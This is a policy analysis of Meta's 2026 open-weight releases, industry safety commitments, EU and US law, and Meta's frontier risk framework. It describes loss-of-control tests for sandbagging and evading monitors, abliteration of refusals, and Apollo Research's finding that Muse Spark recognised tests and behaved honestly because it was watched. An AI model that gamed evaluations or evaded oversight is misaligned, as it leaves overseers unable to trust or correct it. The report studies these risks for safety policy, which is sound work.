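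Zuckerberg's competitive reasons now concerned countries as well as companies. He wanted the United States and its allies to lead in open models, which he expected to account for much of the AI people use. He complained that American developers face restrictions on training data that foreign ones do not, and asked the government to loosen them. He also opposed any policy that would delay American releases by even a month, because competitors copy new ideas so quickly that a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He proposed instead that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that officials could repair critical systems before the public release. He added that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review each model against them.

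Meta also planned to publish the weights of a larger model, according to *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026). In the meantime it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark. A copy of Glimmer's model card on Hugging Face, *Optime 30B*, lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence. It allows any use, including military work and resale by the largest companies, as long as people who pass the model on keep the copyright notices. Glimmer therefore came with fewer restrictions than any of the Llama models above, though it was far smaller than the largest of them.

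Several more Muse models followed within weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first, with weights planned |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Weights under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision about the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, based on Muse Spark 1.2 | Weights under the Muse Model License |

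Wang said Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of every Chinese model and competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of version 1.3, but still intended to publish those of version 1.2.

### Muse Spark Open

It did so on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but a computer still has to hold all 816 billion parameters in memory. Meta showed that two linked Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory could hold them. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 816 of those roughly 1,000 gigabytes.

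Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, explained that many individuals and small firms could therefore run the model outside Meta's own services, so Meta gave it extra safety training. Meta reported that its tests showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and that the model met the thresholds in its safety framework. It put detailed results in the model card but released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised soon.

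People had been using version 1.2 on Meta's services since August, about two months before Meta released the weights. In effect this was a staged release, which gave Meta time to watch for misuse and add the safety training. Meta had not announced how long it would observe the model or what finding would make it cancel the release.

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model so far. In Meta's own comparison, it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, about twice the score of Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines. On MCP-Atlas, where a model has to work out which of 220 software tools to use for a task, it beat every rival Meta listed, including the Chinese ones. It did worse on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, where it scored 76.4 against 85 for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also scored higher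 on that test.

Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that it was the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" and estimated that it had roughly halved the gap to the best Chinese models. He counted more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than every Western open model except Meta's and Reflection's Beam, another new American model. Meta thus had a competitive reason to publish, and it could expect the release to add less to what people could already download than Llama 3.1 405B had in 2024.

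The weights came with a new licence, the Muse Model License, which Meta described as having "limited commercial terms". Riley reported the main ones:

- Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or build it into their own software.
- A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once it has taken more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months.
- Products based on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open".
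- Military and critical infrastructure uses are forbidden.

The revenue limit fits the purpose that Zuckerberg described to Patel in 2024 better than the old user limit did, because it applies only to companies that resell the model. A retailer with yearly revenue of $5 billion can use Muse Spark Open in its own software for free. But the new limit also affects much smaller companies than the old one did. A cloud start-up with yearly revenue of $25 million could host Llama without asking Meta, but needs a deal to host Muse Spark Open. The ban on certain uses would still keep the licence from counting as open source. Meta's announcement used the more accurate term "open-weight", whereas Zuckerberg had written about "open source models" in August.

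### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

Three days before it published Muse Spark Open, Meta introduced its most capable model, Muse Wonder, but did not release its weights. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang explained the decision to Bloomberg by saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

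Both reasons are broad. Security might mean preventing misuse by criminals or keeping the technology away from rival states. Performance is harder to interpret, and perhaps means that Meta doesn't want to give competitors its best work. Wang's rule also differs from the one Zuckerberg gave in April 2024, which concerned a change in what a model can do that would make it irresponsible to publish. Under Wang's rule, a model stays closed while it is Meta's best, however dangerous or harmless it is, and can become available once Meta has something better. Muse Spark 1.2 had two stronger successors by the time Meta published its weights.

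The EU's AI Act may have given Meta another incentive. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, noted that the Act's exemption for open source models rewards this division. The exemption frees developers from some documentation duties, but only if the model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models. Wang did not give this as a reason, and a model of this size, under a licence with commercial limits and forbidden uses, probably would not qualify.

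Wang gave more specific reasons why Meta wanted a strong open model. He expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the centre of their development to be in the United States. Kitson reports that Wang also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome it.

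## What have companies promised together, and what does the law require?

No law in the United States or the European Union bans companies from publishing model weights. Companies have promised more than the law requires, and Meta has joined three of their agreements, at the White House in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House again in 2026. Of the three, only the Seoul agreement could require Meta to withhold a model, and Meta itself decides when a model is too dangerous.

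### The first promises

On 21 July 2023, three days after Meta released Llama 2, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test models for security before release, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

The companies also agreed to treat model weights as core intellectual property, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). This applied only to "unreleased and proprietary" weights, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, so a company could still publish a model's weights if it guarded them until then. The White House's fact sheet added that the companies would release weights only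 when they intended to and had considered the security risks.

This was a weak condition, since the companies didn't agree on which risks to consider or which findings should stop a release. Most of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful overall than any model already available, including GPT-4. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so most of the commitments wouldn't have applied to it even if Meta had released it a week later. Fortune (2023) noted that the companies hadn't settled who would audit them or hold them to account.

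Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September, including Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Facebook and other technology companies founded in 2016, gave more specific advice in October 2023. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists recommended practices for each combination of how capable a model is and how its developer plans to release it (with open weights, as a hosted service, for research, or only inside the company). For the most capable models, the partnership advised starting with restricted access and a staged rollout, and considering open weights only after gaining confidence that the risks were under control.

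This was advice, and no company signed it as a pledge. Meta nevertheless released Muse Spark 1.2 in roughly this order in 2026.

### The Seoul promise, step by step

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published on 21 May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, at a summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted together. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks from its most capable models. The framework has to cover four steps:

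1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it is adequately reduced.
2. It explains how it will measure whether a model has reached a threshold, and it assesses the model before release.
3. It describes the safeguards it will use to keep the risk below the threshold.
4. It estimates the residual risk, meaning what is left after the safeguards, and goes ahead only if this is below the threshold. If no safeguards can keep it there, the company does not develop or deploy the model at all.

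The last step includes the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot mitigate. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* highlighted this promise.

The signatories did not agree on a separate rule for open weights, but the same test can have different results for hosted and published models. Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for a model to give a biology student serious help with making a dangerous virus, and finds that its new model could do this without safeguards. If the company hosts the model, it can train it to refuse, filter requests and check customers' identities, and may reasonably conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it publishes the weights, users can get around all of these protections, so the same model could fail the test.

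This only works if the company counts just the safeguards that would remain effective after the model is published. The Seoul signatories did not state this, and Zuckerberg had left it unclear when Dwarkesh Patel questioned him a month earlier. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should set the triggers in their tests lower, because hosted models have other protections that can reduce some of the risk. They also report that, two years after Seoul, nobody had worked out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

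Several signatories were already publishing weights. Meta was one, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists Mistral AI of France, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Nvidia and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used Chinese open models, did not join. Meta published its framework in February 2025, when the signatories' frameworks were due.

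Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, made a separate set of promises in December 2024 through an industry body called the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and tell the public more about their safety work. But they didn't promise to set thresholds above which they would withhold a model, and they set no special condition for publishing weights. DeepSeek could therefore publish its R1 model the following month without having to show that the model fell below any agreed limit. Zhipu had signed both sets of commitments, so its promises were stricter than DeepSeek's.

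### The agreements of 2026

Meta signed its third agreement on 29 September 2026, alongside Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
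- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The fourth layer resembles the board review that Zuckerberg had promised in his August letter.

Mascellino mentions no separate terms for open weights. The first layer fits them badly because an auditor of a published model can check only what the developer did before publication and what the developer has since learned from public reports. The accord also has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg described it as a start.

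Six weeks later, Meta did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron presented on 9 November. Google, the United States and China did not sign either, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open to new signatures. By the next day, the Dutch government's list included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the company Sakana AI.

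Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains two commitments on outside testing, the second weaker than the first. All signatories commit to following safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Developers in particular agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with their existing arrangements. A developer that wanted to avoid an outside test could probably use the second commitment's qualifications to do so.

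Developers also promised to build ways to shut down models "within their control", which leaves out every copy that someone else has downloaded. In another clause, they addressed open weights directly and acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that finds and suppresses the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusing. The signatories recognised the importance of reducing this danger while preserving the benefits of open weights, but did not agree on how to do it. Stanciuc points out that they also did not agree on any shared risk limits.

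It is hard to infer much from Meta's absence. Meta had agreed in Washington to outside audits only weeks before, and the Paris text was favorable enough to open weights for Mistral AI and Hugging Face to sign it.

### What the law requires

The EU and three American states have passed binding rules for developers of general-purpose models. These rules mostly require developers to test, document and report, and let them decide whether to publish the weights.

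| Law | Applies from | May a developer publish weights? | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most general-purpose models | August 2025 | Yes | A public summary of the training data; also technical documentation, unless the model is open source |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Yes, but it must assess and reduce the risks | All of the above, with no open source exemption, plus reports of serious incidents |
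| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Apparently yes | Similar information, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

### The European exemption and its limit

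Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The maker of an open source model is exempt from the first two requirements.

To qualify, the developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's design, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict companies above a certain number of users. This rules out Llama's licence, and probably Muse Spark Open's too, because of its revenue limit.

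The exemption also stops at models with systemic risk, as Constantin explains. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

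6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

It was therefore nearly four times over the line. The same calculation for Muse Spark Open uses the 42 billion parameters active for each token, so such a model would cross the line after training on about 40 trillion tokens. The Commission can also put a model in the group for other reasons, such as its abilities.

This threshold may soon cover more models than its designers wanted. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people drafting the EU's code of practice said they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to face the systemic-risk rules. They also warned that a fixed computing threshold might not keep identifying the most advanced models.

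A company whose model has systemic risk may still publish the weights. It must first evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

### The code Meta declined to sign

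Companies can use the code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security is meant for models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that Meta would not sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

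Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. It has to demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. Kaplan objected to the code in general terms and didn't claim that it would prevent Meta from publishing weights. The code even lets a company skip the requirements on protecting weights from theft if a more capable open model is already available to download, since a thief would then gain little.

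### Three American states

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks publicly and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

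SB 53 counts giving someone a copy of a model as releasing it, so a developer that publishes weights must publish the same report as one that launches a hosted service. Meta published its full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open after the weights, but the summary that SB 53 requires can't come later than the weights.

SB 53 may not cover Muse Spark Open, however. By the rule of thumb above, a model using 42 billion parameters per token would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold, some 25 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The law also counts some later stages of training that the rule leaves out, but these would have to be enormous to make up the difference. An efficient open model may therefore be quite capable and still fall outside the law, though its developer will need a framework for any larger model it has trained.

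A stricter California bill from 2024, SB 1047, would have banned the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included a similar ban, which the legislature dropped in negotiations with the governor. The final law is close to the one California enacted, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers (2026) explains in *New York RAISE Act*.

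Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could show whether a company followed its own framework when it released a model. But a company with a lax framework could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

### Federal policy on American models

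The federal government has supported open weights more explicitly than any of these states. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said that developers should decide whether to publish their models and that the government should create a supportive environment for open ones.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The White House showed companies the voluntary testing framework on 4 August but did not publish it. According to people who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

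The government asks to test closed models but exempts open-weight ones, which a company can't correct after release. If early testing is useful because it finds dangers before the public gets a model, it should be most useful for open weights. One defence of the exemption is that the best open models have usually been behind the best closed ones, so officials may already have tested something stronger. That defence gets weaker as the gap closes. The exemption may also be temporary, since open models could face review later if their abilities improve sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

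For Meta, the exemption covers Muse Spark Open but may not cover the closed Muse Wonder. Axios reports that officials at the August meeting encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the final one. Six days later, however, Zuckerberg offered unfinished versions in his letter. An early version gives the government more time to prepare, but tests on it may miss abilities the model gains later in training.

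Meta had also lobbied on open weights directly. In July it joined Nvidia, Palantir and others in an open letter against "premature restrictions", which they said would hurt competition and push more users towards Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*).

Congress has not passed a law that settles the matter. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI in public (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

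### Federal policy on Chinese models

Americans are also allowed to download and use Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026 the administration was considering ways to discourage this without a ban, including limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, according to an Axios report summarised in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have blocked Americans from the laboratories' technology without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the department had not done so by mid-October, although some restrictions on government purchases were in place.

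A listing would affect companies that do business with the laboratory more than people who already have its weights. An American cloud company might stop offering the model, but a programmer could keep using a copy saved on a laptop. Export controls on American models have the same limit. They can stop a company from sending secret weights abroad, but can do little about weights that anyone can download. The Biden administration accepted this limit in January 2025, when it introduced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped those controls that May. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

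## What must a model pass before Meta publishes its weights?

No law stops Meta from publishing a model, so the rules that matter most are its own. Meta first set them out in February 2025 in the Frontier AI Framework, to keep the promise it had made in Seoul. A longer version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced it on 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out. By October Meta was using a third name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

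Under the April version, Meta may release a model once it judges that the remaining risk of catastrophe is "moderate or lower". This rule applies whether Meta hosts the model or publishes its weights, but the tests differ because Meta has to assume that some people will train a published model further.

### Which models and dangers count

A general-purpose model falls under the framework if Meta used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it, which is also California's threshold. A model trained with less computing still counts if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models, or to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. Muse Spark Open probably counts for this reason, even if California's law does not cover it.

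Meta looks for possible catastrophes in three domains:

- Chemical and biological weapons: a model might help people with little training make known weapons, or help skilled and well-funded groups make more destructive ones.
- Cybersecurity: a model might make it much cheaper to break into a company's network, to find and exploit unknown flaws in popular software, or to run scams on a huge scale.
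- Loss of control: people might lose the ability to direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to get it back. Meta currently tests whether it could lose the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it in use.

For each domain, Meta writes threat scenarios, chains of events that could end in a catastrophe. In one, a small group with low or moderate skills learns enough from a model to carry out a complex biological procedure. Meta publishes only outlines because the full steps might help an attacker.

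Meta's framework covers only catastrophes that are plausible, devastating, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond repair. These criteria exclude harms that build up slowly or that people can partly undo, which Meta handles under other policies. They also exclude some misuse that is already happening, such as the use of altered open-weight models to make synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

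### From first plans to approval

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Staff describe the planned model, including its expected abilities and how Meta intends to release it. They then choose similar models, from Meta and other companies, to compare it with throughout development.
2. Meta holds workshops to look for new threat scenarios. Its own experts take part, with outside experts where relevant and government officials for some kinds of risk.
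3. Staff test a version of the model that has no safeguards. They keep some of the tests from the people who train the model, so that nobody can train it to pass them.
4. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign the model one of three risk levels.
5. Staff add safeguards that suit the risks and the planned release, and attack them to see whether they hold.
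6. Staff estimate the residual risk. The research or product teams review this estimate, and reviewers from several disciplines join them if needed.
7. The Chief AI Officer or the Director asks for more tests, asks for more safeguards, or approves the release.

The last step suggests that either officer can approve a model alone, but elsewhere in the framework Meta requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, so the two are not independent checks on each other. Alexandr Wang has been Chief AI Officer since he joined Meta in 2025. He also runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, so he is responsible both for building competitive models and for deciding whether they are safe enough.

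Outside experts can advise at several points, but none of them can veto a release.

### The three levels

The level describes the model before safeguards. The table puts Meta's requirements in plain words.

| Level | When a model reaches it | Security for the weights | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Depends on the planned release | Release it, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the form of release |
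| High | Releasing it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Tighter access controls and protection against theft and tampering | Release it only if tested safeguards cut the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned form of release | Tighter access controls, as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Release it on the same condition as a high-risk model, and continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

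In the security column, Meta promises without qualification to protect the weights of a high-risk model, but promises to protect those of a critical-risk model only as far as is commercially practicable, even though their theft would be worse.

These requirements apply equally to open models, controlled API access and closed models, as Meta confirmed in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), its summary of the framework.

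How Meta tests whether a model meets the standards depends on how the model will be released. Testers of a hosted model consider attackers who can only send it requests and try to trick it, but if the weights will be published, they must also consider attackers who train the model further. Meta therefore promises to train the model on dangerous subjects itself before publishing the weights, to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it. It makes the same promise for hosted models that customers can fine-tune.

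As with the Seoul promise, the same model could therefore pass if Meta hosts it but fail if Meta publishes its weights. A model that is critical only because of how Meta plans to release it would no longer be critical if Meta changed the plan.

Meta also promises a preparedness report on each release, covering test results, safeguards and the reasons for its decision. If it later publishes the weights of a model it had only hosted, it must update the report "promptly".

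### Pass marks

Meta gives its most detailed numbers for cybersecurity. Testers first give the model simple puzzles in which it must find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking into a single weakly defended computer. The model gets ten tries at each puzzle. If its success rate over ten tries reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model as high-risk and will not release it in the planned form before running harder tests.

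This mark is easier to reach than it sounds. If a model has a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is about 75%:

1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.75

Meta deliberately uses sensitive tests like this because a model that fails them is unlikely to be dangerous, so staff can save the slow, realistic tests for models that pass. Meta would confirm a high rating if, for example, a model in those slower tests broke through a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or produced a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

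For chemical and biological weapons, testers compare the model with human experts and judge whether it could remove an obstacle that now holds attackers back. Meta gives no numerical threshold for this dangerous ability, but it does give thresholds for refusals. Its example is BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of tricks to get around its refusals.

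By this standard, a model could pass even if it gave unsafe answers to 60% of the questions when attacked, although Meta may raise the pass marks for more capable models or riskier releases. The marks are also hard to apply to published weights, because Meta has set none for a model that someone has fine-tuned to remove its refusals.

To assess the risk of loss of control, testers check whether a model can reliably finish software tasks that take a professional at least two hours. They also check whether it can deliberately change its performance on safety tests, and whether it can carry out a conflicting side task without doing worse at its main one. If it can do any of these, they run harder tests, such as whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta or evade monitoring systems.

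Meta then looks at how the model tends to behave, because a model that can deceive people may rarely do so. Its examples of acceptable results are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour. These thresholds are lenient, and Meta may revise them.

### "Uniquely enable" and "substantially contribute"

In version 1.1 of the Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. In April 2026, Meta made "substantially contribute" the main standard instead. It defines a model that uniquely enables an outcome as "an essential controlling factor" in it, and one that substantially contributes as "a material factor".

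The new standard covers more models. For example, a model might cut the time a small group needs to make a known toxin from two years with textbooks to six months. The model is not essential, because the group could have succeeded without it, but it is surely a material factor.

But the change is smaller than it appears from Meta's change log, where Meta says the new phrase replaced the old one for both the high and critical levels. In version 1.1, a model was already high-risk if it gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario, even if it did not enable the scenario by itself. And in 2026 Meta kept "uniquely enable" for models that are critical because of the danger of releasing them.

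The rule became clearly tighter for models still in development. A model now counts as critical if developing it further could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, even if Meta never releases it. For example, somebody might steal the weights, or the model might act dangerously inside the company. The 2025 table had no such category.

### What happened to the promise to stop?

In 2025 Meta labelled the critical level "Stop development", but its promise was closer to a pause. Development would stop if a model reached this level and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Staff would then investigate whether any other barrier stood between the model and a catastrophe. If they found one, they could add new threat scenarios to the framework and test the model again, and development could resume if the model got a lower rating. If they found none, they could not develop the model further until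 they had identified adequate safeguards.

The label in 2026 is "Develop with Mitigations". Meta does not define the "acceptable levels" of risk at which development may continue, but it says below the table that it will continue only if it has put safeguards in place and validated that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This is stricter than the old rule, under which staff only had to identify adequate safeguards. Meta admits that the security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because too few people could work with the model.

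So Meta would presumably still have to pause, but it no longer explicitly promises to. Under the new wording, Meta needs better evidence before work can continue, but outsiders have a weaker promise to hold it to. Critics who disagreed with Meta about whether a risk was acceptable could have pointed to "stop development" in 2025, but in 2026 they would have to argue about whether the safeguards were good enough.

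At the high risk level, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". This changes little, because both versions require Meta to reduce the risk to moderate before release. The difference is mostly in the label. Under the 2026 version, a model keeps its high rating after Meta adds safeguards, so Meta can release a model it describes as high-risk.

This first rating is the more informative one for published weights because it describes the model without safeguards, which is roughly what a user can get by removing them.

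### Other changes

| Subject | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity | Loss of control added | Tighter |
| Which catastrophes count as new | Those impossible with existing tools and resources | Those impossible with existing tools, leaving out general-purpose AI | Tighter |
| Defences of the network in the hacking scenario | State of the art | Typical for that kind of network | Tighter |
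| Access to a high-risk model before release | A core research team only | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |
| Access to a critical model | A small number of experts only | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Clearer responsibility |
| What Meta publishes | Model cards, research papers and similar material | A preparedness report on each frontier release | Tighter |
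| Open releases | Meta intends to continue them | Meta shares weights if this is consistent with the framework | Weaker commitment to openness |

The second row matters most for a company that publishes models. Under the 2025 wording, a published AI model could become one of the "existing tools". Once enough companies had released models that could help with an attack, Meta could have argued that the danger was no longer new and left it out. The 2026 wording prevents this by comparing the danger with what it would be in a world without general-purpose AI.

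But the same idea remains elsewhere in the document. To measure uplift, Meta may compare people who use its model with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". As other companies' models improve, this control group will do better and the measured uplift will shrink. It is unclear which comparison Meta would follow if the two gave different results.

Meta announced Muse Spark Open without explaining how its newest framework, whose name includes "Superintelligence", differs from the April version. Under the April version, any update should come with a change log and a justification.

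### Will the board have a say?

The April framework gave Meta's board only general oversight of compliance. In an August 2026 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta was therefore giving its "independent board of directors" the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. He encouraged other leading companies to do something similar.

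This would bring in people who do not work for the Chief AI Officer, but how much it would change depends on details missing from the letter. Zuckerberg chairs the board, and he did not say that only the independent directors would vote. He also did not say whether the review would come before a release or whether the directors could block a model that failed it. Since he controls most of the shareholder votes, he can replace directors who disagree with him. He acknowledged in the letter that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", but argued that the chief executives of all the leading AI companies have extensive authority over releases.

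It is unclear whether the new structure was working by the time Meta published Muse Spark Open two months later. Meta announced that the model had met the framework's thresholds but did not mention the board. The framework's new name might mean that the directors had approved new criteria, but Meta did not say who had approved them.

### The case of Muse Spark Open

A small model such as Muse Glimmer can pass without much difficulty. A copy of its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Under the April rules, a model whose risk is moderate or lower in every domain before safeguards needs no specific protection against the threat scenarios.

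Muse Spark Open was a harder case, because Meta had already found that earlier closed versions of Muse Spark were dangerous without safeguards. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the first version's chemical and biological abilities probably reached the high level. Meta still released it to power its Meta AI assistant, because it judged that several layers of safeguards had dealt with the risk. Meta said it had filtered the training data, trained the model to behave safely, added guardrails to the product and monitored live traffic automatically. Only the data filtering and safety training would carry over to published weights.

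Outsiders had also tested the first Muse Spark. In *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular found that the model had a solid basic knowledge of hacking. Researchers at the University of Maryland had built PropensityBench, which gives a model simulated access to harmful tools and checks whether it chooses them under pressure, such as a shortage of resources. According to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Muse Spark was less inclined to take harmful actions than other leading models.

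The second result is hard to interpret because Muse Spark is unusually good at recognising tests, which makes its good behaviour in them weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that a nearly finished version recognised tests more often than any other model it had observed. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated.

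Meta's ratings of later versions also depended on how it planned to release them. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta rated a version with stronger reasoning as moderate or lower "when deployed within Meta AI", based on a smaller set of tests and on safeguards carried over from the first Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) found that Muse Spark 1.1 also reached the high level before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every domain.

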